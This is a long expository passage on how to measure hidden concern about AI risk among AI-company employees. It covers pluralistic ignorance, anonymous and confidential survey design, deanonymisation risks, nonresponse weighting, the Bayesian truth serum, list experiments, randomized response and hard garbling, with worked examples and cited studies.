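The researcher's remark is a belief about what his colleagues think. He had worked at OpenAI for years and knew its staff far better than any outsider, but he would have formed the same impression if many of them were hiding their worries from him and from one another. His remark is therefore evidence that staff are indifferent only to the extent that insiders judge one another correctly, and nobody has tested whether they do.

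### What each explanation predicts

Pluralistic ignorance, preference falsification, real disagreement and indifference can all produce a quiet office, but they differ in what a thorough survey would find.

| Explanation | Private concern | Expressed concern | Average guess about colleagues' concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | High | Usually low | Far below private concern |
| Preference falsification | Higher than expressed concern | Low, and some worried staff say that they are comfortable | Accurate if people see through one another, too low if they don't |
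| Real disagreement | Divided, and unworried staff can give reasons | Close to private concern | Close to private concern |
| Indifference | Low, and many staff have no settled view | Low | Close to private concern |
| Data from frontier companies | Interviews, but no reliable count | Signatures, public posts and news reports | A few people's impressions, but no survey |

Expressed concern has the most data. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show that not everyone at these companies is indifferent, but the number of signatures shows little about those who said nothing. If a fifth of a company's staff sign a letter, they could be the only ones who are worried, or four-fifths of the staff could be worried, with three-fifths staying silent.

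A reliable count of private concern would be enough to tell these two companies apart, but not to tell whether the silent staff at the second one knew about each other's concern. That depends on the guesses in the last column. If they did know, the second company would have an open secret rather than pluralistic ignorance.

More than one explanation may hold within a company. A safety team might discuss extinction openly while the sales staff give it no thought, and some engineers might each believe they are the only one who is nervous. A company-wide average would hide these differences.

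The few accounts that insiders have given of their colleagues' views differ. The OpenAI researcher thought that most of his colleagues had no strong views, whereas the sources who spoke to Mills thought that many employees were alarmed. Both may have been right about the people they knew. Opinion may also have shifted, since the researcher wrote before the dismissals of October 2026, and the models that alarmed people in November were new. Or one side may have misjudged the company. The sources could have overestimated how many people shared their alarm, through the false consensus effect, or the researcher could have mistaken his colleagues' silence for a lack of strong views.

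Some insiders may have no firm impression of what their colleagues believe. Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, which surveys beliefs about existential risk, told Scientific American that she did not know what all her colleagues there believed about it, and that their views varied more than people thought. If she is unsure about her own office, an engineer at a company with thousands of employees has little chance of knowing. Pluralistic ignorance involves confident mistakes rather than uncertainty, so a survey would need to ask staff both what they think their colleagues believe and how sure they are.

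Suppose such a survey at OpenAI found that the average employee confidently guessed that 15% of colleagues were worried about extinction. The researcher's impression would be an example of pluralistic ignorance if half of the staff were worried, but accurate if 15% were.

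## Anonymous surveys

Learning whether 15% or 50% of a company's staff are worried would require a survey that nervous people were willing to answer. The US government surveyed its own workforce for two decades and documented the procedure in detail. According to *Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results* (2024), the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, invited 1,645,841 employees to take part that year. The questions concerned managers and working conditions, but a survey about AI risk would go through the same steps, each of which can go wrong.

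OPM began with a list of 1,741,334 people on the payroll in November 2023 and removed about 95,000, including those who had since left. Contractors were not eligible. At a company that doubles in size every year, as OpenAI roughly did for a time, a six-month-old list would omit the newest 29% of the current staff.

OPM then emailed everyone a link, followed by reminders. Some recipients wrote to the help desk to ask whether the survey was legitimate, and others asked how it would protect members of small groups. Many more may have had the same doubts and deleted the email.

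OPM calculated most percentages only from people who had expressed an opinion, leaving out blanks and answers of "do not know". This method could mislead in a survey about AI risk. Suppose 200 people respond, of whom 90 are worried, 60 are not and 50 don't know. The published figure would be 60% worried, although only 45% of respondents said they were. The result would omit the 50 people with no settled view, who are the best evidence of indifference.

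Finally, statisticians adjust for groups that responded less often, hide the results of very small groups and write the reports. Under a checklist from OPM, agencies brief their leaders first and then share the results with employees. A company might skip sharing the results with employees.

### Who can see the answers

In an anonymous survey, not even the organizer can connect an answer to a person. In a confidential survey, the organizer can make the connection but promises not to reveal it. OPM's survey was confidential, since its records showed which employees had returned a questionnaire. *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019), from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), assured staff that their answers would not pass through NIH servers. A contractor held the answers, and NIH received results only for work units.

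An employee can often tell whether a survey is anonymous or only confidential. If reminders go only to people who haven't answered, someone is tracking who has. Tracking also lets the organizer stop people from answering twice and check which departments are missing. But a confidential survey protects employees only if the people who hold the data keep it private, and who holds it can change.

In June 2026 OPM announced that each agency would run its own survey. Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026) warned that leaders would probably find it easier to look up individual answers, and that fearful employees might skip the survey or answer favorably. This was a prediction, and the Partnership, a nonprofit, runs a competing survey, but the reasoning applies to any employer. An outside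 surveyor lacks a company's complete staff list and can't give employees time to answer, but employees may find it easier to trust with a complaint about the company.

In the wine-tasting experiment, students who had conformed graded the dissenter more generously in private, which is some evidence that privacy makes people franker. But those students were hiding their opinions from strangers, not from an employer who could fire them. A promise of anonymity also won't make employees franker if they don't believe it.

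A company could test whether staff trust its promise of anonymity by sending a randomly chosen half of them a survey with personal links and the other half the same survey with one shared link. If a larger share of respondents in the shared-link group reported worry, anonymity probably made a difference. But the company wouldn't know whether people had answered more honestly or more worried people had chosen to respond.

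### Finding one person in the results

A survey can identify people without asking for their names. Suppose a survey of six AI companies asks for each person's employer, team and years of service, with 20 kinds of team and five bands of service to choose from. That makes 600 possible combinations, so if 300 people respond, many will be the only one with theirs. A manager who sees a worried answer from someone with over five years on the security team may know who wrote it.

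OPM guarded against this in its public data. It named only agencies and large divisions with at least 500 respondents, and gave age only as over or under 40. It then counted how many people shared each combination of workplace and personal details. If fewer than five people shared a combination, it removed their details one at a time until each person matched a larger group or had no details left.

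In its reports, OPM also hid the result for any background category with fewer than four people. Readers can sometimes work out a single hidden number from the others. In an example from OPM, the 100 respondents consist of 50 non-supervisors, 25 team leaders, 15 supervisors, eight managers and two senior leaders. If the report hid only the senior leaders' 2%, readers could find it by subtracting the other percentages from 100, so OPM hid all five figures. When two categories were too small, it hid only those two, because subtraction would reveal only their total.

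Larger minimum group sizes protect anonymity better but hide more results. The Partnership for Public Service does not share data on demographic groups with fewer than 30 respondents. At an AI company, the same rule would hide the opinions of most small teams, including safety teams whose opinions might matter most. Even a large group offers no protection if everyone in it gives the same answer. If all 30 members of a team say they are worried, their manager knows what each of them thinks.

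Comment boxes are a newer danger because AI models can sometimes identify an author from a single text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested this without letting the models search the web. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. On a subset of 2,000 reviews, giving the model a public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy to 76%. A manager could use the staff directory as a similar, often shorter, list.

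The risk of being identified from a written comment varies widely. Models recognize people whose published writing was in their training data, and they almost never identified anyone else. A well-known researcher therefore has much more reason to be careful than a recruiter. Short texts are also safer. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of only 14% of stories under 500 words, and most survey comments are far shorter than that. In a smaller set of private reviews, having another model reword the text cut the accuracy of two models other than Fable 5.2 from about 41% to about 15%.

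The facts in a comment can identify its author even if the writing style does not. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI models with web search on 24 interviews that scientists had given to Anthropic for a public dataset. The models linked six interviews to specific scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that AI agents could work out identities from scattered details that were harmless on their own. An employee who writes "after we delayed the March evaluation, I was told to drop it" may have revealed her identity to her manager. It would be safer for an outside organizer to summarize the comments and withhold the originals.

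### What 200 answers reveal about 1,000 people

Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees answer a survey, and 120 of them (60%) are worried. If none of the other 800 are worried, the share of all employees who are worried is 120 in 1,000, or 12%. If all 800 are, it is 920 in 1,000, or 92%. The answers alone can't rule out anything in between. The gap between the two limits always equals the share of employees who did not respond.

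Nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't, could lead to overstating or understating how worried employees are about risk. Worried employees may be more eager than others to answer, but they may also be more afraid to.

Weighting is the standard correction. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 employees work on safety, 80 of them respond, and 72 of those (90%) are worried. Of the other 900 employees, 120 respond, and 48 of those (40%) are worried. Safety staff make up 40% of respondents but only 10% of the company. Weighting each group by its share of the company lowers the estimated proportion of worried employees from 60% to 45%.

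The weighted estimate is better, but the limits are still 12% and 92%. Weighting assumes that people who did not answer resemble colleagues in the same group who did, and the answers cannot confirm this. For its smallest units, the Partnership for Public Service's *Data Dashboard* appropriately gives unweighted results, with a warning that they represent only the people who responded.

A fact about the whole company can narrow the range. Suppose 200 of its 1,000 employees have signed a public letter about AI risk, and 100 of the survey's 200 respondents say they signed it. Signers are a fifth of the staff but half of the respondents, which suggests that worried people were more likely to answer. If every signer is worried, the 100 who did not respond also raise the lower limit from 12% to 22%. However, asking respondents whether they signed adds a detail that could identify them.

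The best remedy is to pick some of the nonrespondents at random and try much harder to reach them. Suppose an outsider picks 80 of the 800 and persuades 72 to answer, and 27 of those are worried. Depending on the views of the 8 who still didn't answer, between 27 and 35 of the 80 are worried. Scaling this up to all 800 and adding the 120 worried people from the original survey gives a range of 39% to 47% for the company. Allowing for chance in who was picked widens the range to roughly 31% to 55%, which is still far narrower than before. Eighty people chosen at random are more useful than another few hundred volunteers. But the outsider has to know who has not answered, which a fully anonymous survey makes impossible.

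### Proving employment without giving a name

An outside organizer must also check that respondents work where they say they do. Otherwise activists, rivals or the company itself could fill the survey with responses from invented employees. But any strong proof of employment, such as a work email address, would identify the respondent. Uncertainty about where respondents worked already limits what readers can learn from the survey that Mousicos reported.

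The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) faces this conflict in its own survey, which is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey's structure and questions. The core survey takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension, and respondents may skip any question, even the one about where they work. AIWI recommends using a personal device and a private network.

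AIWI does not ask for names. To check who is responding, it looks at how people reached the survey, asks about details that only insiders should know, and searches for contradictory answers. None of these checks is strong on its own, because people can forward a link, former employees know the details, and a careful impostor will avoid contradictions. Since AIWI does not use cookies or record internet addresses, it may also struggle to tell 20 respondents from one person who answers 20 times.

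AIWI's assurances are not entirely consistent either. On its survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also lists monitoring "metadata on survey completion" among the ways it checks respondents. It may mean only that it records how long people take and not where they connect from, but a nervous employee would want that clarified.

AIWI has said it will publish a report, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. The results may not settle whether pluralistic ignorance exists at these companies, because the topics AIWI lists do not include what respondents think their colleagues believe. Those topics are awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and channels for disclosure.

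AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described some findings from an earlier survey in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI had shared a separate survey link for each company through its network, and later called publicly for responses. About half of respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and over 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers. People in AIWI's network are unlikely to be typical of AI company staff. But they should know more about such organizations than their colleagues do, so the share who cannot name one may well be even higher among all staff.

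A better model is an election, in which a clerk checks each voter's name against a list and the voter then puts a ballot with no name on it in a box. For a survey, one organization could confirm that a person works at a company and give them a random code, while a second organization collected the answers and accepted each code only once. Neither organization alone could match names to answers. Together they could do so by comparing records, unless they used a cryptographic method called a blind signature, which lets the first organization approve a code without seeing it.

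Even this leaves a trace if the code goes to a work inbox, and Koch's interviewer remarked that people may not want to confirm through their work email that they are taking a survey about whistleblowing. Sending a code to every employee would solve that problem, because receiving one would no longer show that someone was taking the survey. But the organizer would need a staff list, which the company would probably have to supply.

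### Asking about colleagues as well

A survey needs two questions to detect pluralistic ignorance. The first could be "Are you worried that this company releases models before it has tested them enough?" The second would be "Out of every 100 people who answer this survey, how many will say yes to that question?" If 60% say yes and the average guess is 15, respondents have greatly underestimated how many of them are worried.

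The second question asks people to guess how survey respondents answered, because the organizer will have those answers and can check every guess. Rewarding the closest guesses gives people a reason to think carefully and not to use the guess to make a point. The reward must not reveal who won it, so the organizer might show a gift-card code on the last page or let winners choose a charity.

The disadvantage is that a respondent may think most of her colleagues are calm but expect the worried ones to answer. She might guess 50% for the survey while believing that the company figure is 15%. Asking about all employees avoids this confusion but brings back the nonresponse problem. In the company of 1,000, an average guess of 15% is within the possible range of 12% to 92%, so the first 200 answers could not prove it wrong, but it is well below the 31% to 55% from the random follow-up. Careful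 surveyors would ask about both groups and put the same questions to the people they reached in the follow-up, since their guesses might also differ.

### Scoring answers that nobody can check

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed a way to reward honest answers about people's own views as well as good guesses. He called it the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. An answer then earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the formula, the score for an answer is

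log (actual share giving the answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of 100 predictions is the 100th root of their product, and is usually a little below the ordinary average. In the team of 100 with 60 worried members, if the worried members predict that 19% of the team is worried and the others predict 9%, the geometric mean is about 14%. With natural logarithms, "worried" then scores log(0.60 ÷ 0.14), or about 1.45. "Not worried" scores about −0.75, because 40% of the team gave that answer and the geometric mean of the predictions for it was about 85%.

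This scoring gives both worried and unworried people a reason to answer honestly, because they answer before they know the result and their own views affect what they expect it to be. A worried member thinks that 19% of the team is worried and that the unworried members predict only 9%. She therefore expects worry to be more common than the team predicts, and expects to score 0.61 for "worried" and −0.09 for "not worried". An unworried member thinks that 9% are worried and that those members predict 19%. He expects to score 0.01 for "not worried" and −0.07 for "worried", so he should be honest too, though he has much less to gain.

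The full method also scores the predictions. A member who correctly predicted 60% would get 0, while predictions of 19% and 9% would get about −0.41 and −0.81.

Weaver and Prelec tested the serum with a quiz in which participants said which names and terms they recognized. A third of the items did not exist, so claims to recognize them were false. In the first experiment, with 133 people, the third with the highest truth-serum scores won $25 each, while winners in the control group were picked at random. People whose winnings depended on their scores claimed to recognize fewer of the fake items and about as many of the real ones. This held even when the researchers also offered everyone ten cents for each item they said they recognized.

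The researchers had told participants that an MIT professor invented the method and that it rewarded honesty, so some may have answered honestly because they thought lies would be detected. That cannot be the only reason, since people in another experiment who received truth-serum payments without any explanation also claimed fewer fake items as the survey went on.

The theory behind the serum depends on strong assumptions, and pluralistic ignorance makes some of them less plausible. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists among them a large group and a common prior, which means that everyone has the same expectations about how opinion is divided before considering their own. A safety researcher and a salesperson at the same company probably have different expectations. The serum also requires people to treat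 their own view as evidence of what others think. A worried employee who thinks she is a complete exception would predict the same share of worried colleagues as an unworried employee would, and would see no advantage in telling the truth.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that, according to Prelec, two conditions shrink the reward for honesty toward zero. In the first, people already know how common each answer is. Everyone in the open-secret team correctly predicts that 60% are worried, so both answers score exactly zero. In the second, people give the same answer for different reasons. If "worried" covers both a faulty product and the end of humanity, one person's worry is a poor guide to how many others will say they are worried. A narrower question helps with this.

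The most serious difficulty is that honesty is the best strategy only for people who expect others to be honest. An employee who thinks her worried colleagues will lie may expect "worried" to be a surprisingly rare answer, and lie as well. The stakes were also lower in the experiment, where lying earned ten cents an item and the prize for honesty was $25. A prize of that size would not persuade an engineer to answer honestly if she thinks doing so could get her fired, so the serum cannot replace a survey that protects her identity.

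## List experiments and randomized answers

An engineer who fears for her job may still answer honestly if nobody can tell her opinion from her answer, even when they know the answer is hers. Several survey methods hide individual opinions this way by mixing something irrelevant into each person's answer. Researchers know how much they have added on average, so they can estimate how common a view is without learning who holds it.

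### Reporting a count

Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the list experiment in her 1984 dissertation. Suppose an organizer divides a company's staff into two halves at random and shows one half these statements:

- I drank coffee this morning.
- I own a bicycle.
- I have read a novel in the past month.
- I have a brother.

In a list experiment, a random half of the staff sees four statements, and the other half sees the same four plus a fifth, "I am worried that this company releases models before it has tested them enough." Everyone reports how many statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the average count is 1.9 for the short list and 2.3 for the long one, the extra 0.4 comes from the fifth statement, so about 40% of the staff are worried. An engineer who answers "3" does not reveal whether she is worried.

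The calculation assumes that adding the fifth statement doesn't change how people answer the other four, and that people count truthfully. The first assumption fails if the fifth statement makes people suspicious of the whole list. The second fails if a worried engineer doesn't trust the method and leaves the fifth statement out of her count.

Some counts also reveal whether a person is worried. If all four neutral statements are true of a worried engineer, her honest answer is 5, which reveals her worry. This is called the ceiling effect, and if people in her position answer 4 instead, the estimate will be too low. An answer of 0 reveals that a person is not worried, which is called the floor effect. That could be awkward at a company where colleagues expect everyone to take the risks seriously.

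One precaution is to include two neutral statements that cannot both be true, such as "I slept less than six hours last night" and "I slept more than eight hours last night", so that nobody reaches 5. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) describes another, which is to replace the neutral statements with a number that has no fixed maximum. People might report how many cups of coffee they drank last week and add one if they are worried. No total would then prove that someone is worried, though a total of 0 would still prove that they are not.

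The neutral statements should also be about things the company doesn't know. If they were about job titles and years of service, a manager could work out how many were true of an engineer and see whether her answer was one higher.

### Looking for impossible results

In 2012 Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai published a test for some failures of these assumptions. Suppose 10% of people given the short list answer 0, but 15% of those given the long list do. Anyone who answers 0 to the long list would also have answered 0 to the short one, so the long-list figure should not be higher. Subtracting the long-list figure from the short-list figure gives the share of people who are worried and to whom no neutral statement applies, which here would be −5%. The test checks whether negative shares are too large to be due to chance.

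Passing the test does not show that people told the truth. If every worried engineer left out the fifth statement, the two halves would give the same answers, so the test would detect nothing wrong and the estimate of concern would be zero. As *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) explains, researchers cannot check whether people answered the sensitive item truthfully, because they don't know the true answers.

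### How many people a list experiment needs

The main disadvantage of list experiments is their imprecision. Only half the respondents see the sensitive statement, and coffee and bicycles add noise to everyone's count. If the counts in each half have a standard deviation of 1, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two halves. With 300 respondents this is about 23 percentage points, so an estimate of 40% could mean anything from 17% to 63%. With 2,000 respondents, it is about 9 points. A direct question would have margins of about 6 and 2 points.

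At a company where 2,000 people respond, a list experiment could easily show whether 15% or 50% of them are worried. For a team of 100, the margin of error is nearly 40 percentage points even if everyone answers, because who sees which list is still random. For a team of 20, it is close to 90 points, which makes the result worthless.

*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) calculated that a typical list experiment needs 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. A list experiment can still be closer to the truth if enough people answer the direct question dishonestly. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, dishonesty must shift the direct result by more than 5.6 percentage points to justify a list experiment with 1,000 respondents, or by more than 3.9 points with 2,000. Researchers comparing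 the two methods with 1,000 respondents would have an 80% chance of detecting dishonesty only if it shifted the direct result by about 16 points.

In a double list experiment, everyone answers two lists with different neutral statements. Half the respondents see the sensitive statement on list A, and the other half see it on list B. Averaging the two estimates cuts the variance roughly in half compared with a single list, which reduces the margin of error for 300 people from 23 percentage points to 16.

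*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used this design with online study participants. Only about 1% of those who saw the sensitive item hit the ceiling by counting every statement on the list. Blair and Imai's test detected no problem. The estimates differed by 6.7 points depending on the order of the lists, but the uncertainty was large enough that this could be chance.

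### What list experiments have found

Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases where researchers had expected people to answer dishonestly. The differences were typically smaller than 10 percentage points. People underreported selling their votes by about 8 points, but they seemed honest about their racial and religious prejudices. The clearest misreporting was under authoritarian governments, where people overstated their support for the government by an average of 14 points across 21 studies.

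Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport their views only when they think someone might learn their answer, prefers a particular answer and could punish them for giving a different one. At an AI company, such pressures could push employees in opposite directions. If a tenth of the staff understate their worry when asked directly and another tenth overstate it, the direct question and the list experiment will give the same estimate, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that everyone answered honestly.

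Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they rarely knew the truth, so a gap between the two methods measures dishonesty only if the list experiment worked. Of the 166 list experiments with enough information to check, 160 passed Blair and Imai's test, though researchers may have left failed ones unpublished. Of all 264 list experiments, 98 had samples so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth.

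### Vladimir Putin and Fidel Castro

The best-known attempt to detect preference falsification this way concerns Vladimir Putin. In January 2015, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues showed half of about 1,600 Russians the names of three other politicians and the other half the same names plus Putin's. People said how many of the politicians they supported. The averages were 1.11 without Putin and 1.92 with him, which implies that 81% supported him, compared with 86% when asked directly. The researchers concluded in *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017) that his popularity was mostly genuine.

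When they repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, the list estimates were 9 to 23 points below the direct ones. This gap may not mean that Russians had become more afraid to admit that they opposed him, because the researchers also found a gap for Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians have no obvious reason to pretend to like. In March 2021, 56% of respondents said directly that they supported Castro, but the list estimate was 34%. For the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, the figures were 61% and 39%.

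Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, attribute such gaps to artificial deflation, a tendency for respondents to undercount more as a list gets longer. They think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they could not be sure. Their lists showed little or no drop for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, which deflation alone doesn't explain. They suggest that people may have been afraid to admit supporting him when asked directly, which would have offset the undercounting.

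In Russia, deflation could make people look less honest than they were, but at an AI company it could make staff look more honest than they are. Suppose 60% of the staff are worried but only 40% admit it when asked directly. If deflation lowers the list estimate by 20 points, both methods will give 40%, and the company will conclude that nobody is hiding concerns.

Frye and colleagues recommend that researchers always run a placebo list like the one with Castro. An organizer at an AI company could show a third group the four neutral statements plus "I ate breakfast today", and also ask about breakfast directly. If the list gave a much lower figure for breakfast than the direct question did, the list estimate of worry would probably be too low as well. But the placebo list would take respondents away from the main experiment, which already needs more respondents than most companies can supply.

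### Coins and dice

Randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, adds the noise with a die or a coin. In a version of Warner's design, each employee rolls a die that nobody else can see. If it shows 1 to 4, she says whether the statement "I am worried" is true. If it shows 5 or 6, she says whether "I am not worried" is true. Nobody else knows which statement she answered.

If p is the chance of getting the "I am worried" statement, the share of people who are worried is

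(share answering "true" + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

Here p is 2/3. If 140 of 300 people answer "true", the formula gives 40% as the share who are worried. A manager who learned that an engineer had said "true" would raise his estimate of the chance that she is worried only from 40% to 57%. Setting p to 1/2 would protect her completely, but then nobody could use the answers to estimate how many people at the company are worried.

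A simpler design uses a coin. People who get heads say "yes", and people who get tails answer truthfully. If 70% say "yes", 50 points come from those who got heads and 20 from the half who got tails, so 40% of people are worried. A "yes" again means a 57% chance that the person is worried. The estimate is more precise than with the die, but a "no" now proves that a person is not worried.

### Checking the methods against a real vote

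In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception, although most commentators had expected it to pass. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, tested the accuracy of several survey methods against the official count. They surveyed 2,655 people who had voted in 19 counties where 65.3% of voters had opposed the amendment.

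Only 30% of respondents admitted voting "no" when asked directly, while 45% said they had voted "yes" and nearly 20% gave no answer. After the researchers weighted the results and averaged them across counties, the direct question underestimated the "no" vote by 23.6 points. The list experiment was off by 14.9 points and randomized response by 4.0.

With the coin method, 68.5% of those who answered said "yes". Subtracting the 50% who should have got heads leaves 18.5%, and dividing that by the 50% who should have got tails gives 37% for "yes" and 63% for "no", which is very close to the official count.

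The list experiment failed Blair and Imai's test. Of the people given the long list, 5% said that all five items applied to them, while only 2% of those given the short list said that all four did. Artificial deflation can't explain the failure, because the list experiment overestimated how many people had voted "yes", which was the added item.

The coin method's accuracy is a little surprising, because people used the coin badly. In a practice question, 65% of those willing to say how their coin had landed reported heads. If the surplus over 50% consists of people who said "heads" without flipping a coin, the corrected estimate of the "no" vote falls to about 55%, which is still much more accurate than the direct question's estimate.

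This evidence is unusually strong because few studies can check private answers against an official record. But it covers a single vote, and the researchers chose the counties because they expected many dishonest answers there, so the direct question may work better elsewhere. Only about 5% of the voters they tried to reach took part, so nonresponse bias is possible. The comparison between methods is more reliable than any single estimate, because the same bias would have affected them all.

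### Letting software add the noise

In randomized response surveys, people often ignore the instructions and give the least sensitive answer, according to evidence cited by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022) in a draft of their study of harassment among garment workers. For example, an unworried engineer who gets heads is supposed to say that she is worried, but she may refuse.

Hard garbling leaves the noise to a computer. The respondent answers honestly, and the software records every "yes" as "yes" but also turns a random share q of the "no" answers into "yes". The true share is then

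(observed share − q) ÷ (1 − q)

Suppose q is 0.2 and the record shows 44% "yes". The true share is (0.44 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 30%. In a group of 100, 30 people said "yes" and 70 said "no", and the software changed 14 of the "no" answers to "yes". If a manager obtains the record and confronts a worried engineer, the engineer can say that she answered "no" and the software changed it.

The table compares the methods at a large company where 40% of the staff are worried. It assumes that respondents are chosen at random and follow the instructions.

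| Method | Margin with 300 people | Margin with 2,000 people | Answers that give someone away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 6 points | 2 points | Any answer |
| List experiment | 23 points | 9 points | 5 shows worry, 0 shows no worry |
| Double list experiment | 16 points | 6 points | 5 shows worry, 0 on the long list shows no worry |
| Warner's method, with a die | 17 points | 7 points | None |
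| Randomized response, with a coin | 10 points | 4 points | "No" shows no worry |
| Hard garbling, q = 0.2 | 7 points | 3 points | A recorded "no" shows no worry |

Hard garbling can be even more precise than the table suggests. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) notes that researchers can keep track of how many answers the software changed. If 14 of the 44 recorded "yes" answers were originally "no", then exactly 30 people said "yes". But in a small team, knowing the number of changes makes it easier to guess who really said "yes".

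### Harassment in Bangladeshi garment factories

The first test of hard garbling in a real workplace took place in 2021. A large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh suspected that it was hearing about only a small part of the harassment in its factories. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2024), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 of the company's workers by phone about their direct supervisors. They told the workers that senior management would see the results.

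Some workers, chosen at random, answered directly. The interviewers told the others that the system would record every "yes" correctly but would sometimes record a "no" as "yes", so that at least one in five workers would have a "yes" on record. The interviewers then asked two questions to check that people understood.

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | 95% margin on the increase |
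|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 4.2 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 3.7 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 3.8 points |

With garbling, the reported rates of physical and sexual harassment more than tripled, but the true effect could be as small as one percentage point or as large as eight. Removing questions that could identify a worker's team had no clear effect, and neither did having interviewers chat with workers to build trust. This suggests that deniability mattered more to the workers than assurances about privacy.

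Nobody knows the true rate of harassment in these factories, so a higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Garbling might have encouraged a few false complaints by making it safer to say "yes". Still, an earlier survey of 1,500 garment workers suggests that direct questions miss a lot of harassment: 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it. Several people can witness the same incident, but a twentyfold difference is hard to explain that way alone.

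Boudreau and colleagues warn that the effect could change if a company used garbling permanently. Managers might retaliate more harshly to make up for their uncertainty about who had complained, and workers might start falsely accusing good managers. A company also can't fairly fire a supervisor over a complaint that the garbling may have created. A survey of opinions about AI risk avoids that last problem, because nobody needs to act on any one person's answer.

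### Using these methods at an AI company

No published study has used a list experiment, randomized response or hard garbling to measure concern about risk among AI developers. AIWI does not mention adding noise to the answers in its survey, so if someone identified a respondent, she could not claim that a coin flip or a computer had changed her answer.

Hard garbling looks like the best choice for most companies, because its margins of error are small and respondents have little to do. But they have to trust the software, because they can't see whether it changes anyone's answers, while an engineer who flips her own coin can see that she is protected. Publishing the code would help, although respondents would still have to believe that the organizer was running it.

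Garbling also protects people less when their view is common. If 60 of 100 employees are worried and q is 0.2, the software turns eight of the 40 "no" answers into "yes", for a total of 68. A manager who saw a recorded "yes" could be 88% sure it was real. Raising q to 0.5 would lower this to 75% but make the estimate less precise. Employees in pluralistic ignorance would probably feel safer than these percentages imply, because someone who thinks only 15 colleagues are worried expects most of the recorded "yes" answers to be false.

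These methods are a poor fit for second-order beliefs. They estimate how many people would say "yes" to a statement, whereas a guess about how many colleagues are worried is a number. An organizer could use "I think that most of my colleagues are worried about this" as the sensitive statement, but this would show only how many people believe it, not whether the others would guess 5% or 45%. Estimating the average guess would require several statements with different cutoffs, and enough respondents for each.

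Guesses need less protection than opinions. An engineer can guess that 15% of her colleagues are worried without saying whether she is. Her guess hints slightly at her own view, because worried people tend to give higher guesses, but it reveals far less than a direct answer would. The organizer can therefore randomize people's answers about themselves and ask for their guesses openly. Suppose 300 employees respond, 60% of them are worried and the average guess is 15%. The estimate from the randomized answers would have a margin of error of about 7 points, and the average guess a margin of about 2 if guesses typically differ from the average by 15 points. The 45-point gap would be obvious. A list experiment, with a margin of 23 points, would also detect it but could not reliably detect a gap of 20.

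The question about colleagues has to be about what they really think, not what the computer records. With q at 0.2, if 60% of a company's employees are worried, 68% of the recorded answers will be "yes", so an employee who correctly predicted that figure would seem to have overestimated her colleagues' worry by 8 points.

The organizer can still compare the guesses of worried and unworried staff when answers are garbled. In the team of 100 where the worried members guess 19 and the others guess 9, everyone with a recorded "no" is unworried, so their average guess is 9. The 68 people with a recorded "yes" include 60 worried and eight unworried members, and their average guess is about 17.8. Removing eight guesses of 9 leaves an average of 19 for the worried members, though the organizer never learns who they are.

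## Internal forums and reporting channels

A survey lets employees voice a worry once or twice a year. At other times, an engineer who thinks a model needs more testing can post in a company chat channel or report her worry to somebody with the power to delay the release. A post lets her colleagues know she is worried but may not lead to action, while a report may lead to action without her colleagues learning of her worry. If 30 engineers each file a confidential report about the same release, the compliance officer knows that 30 people are worried, but each engineer still knows only about herself. A reporting channel can therefore work very well without reducing pluralistic ignorance.

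### What people can learn from a forum

In a chat program such as Slack, a post appears under its author's name, and anyone in the channel can reply or add an emoji. Hovering over the emoji shows who added it, so even a thumbs-up isn't anonymous.

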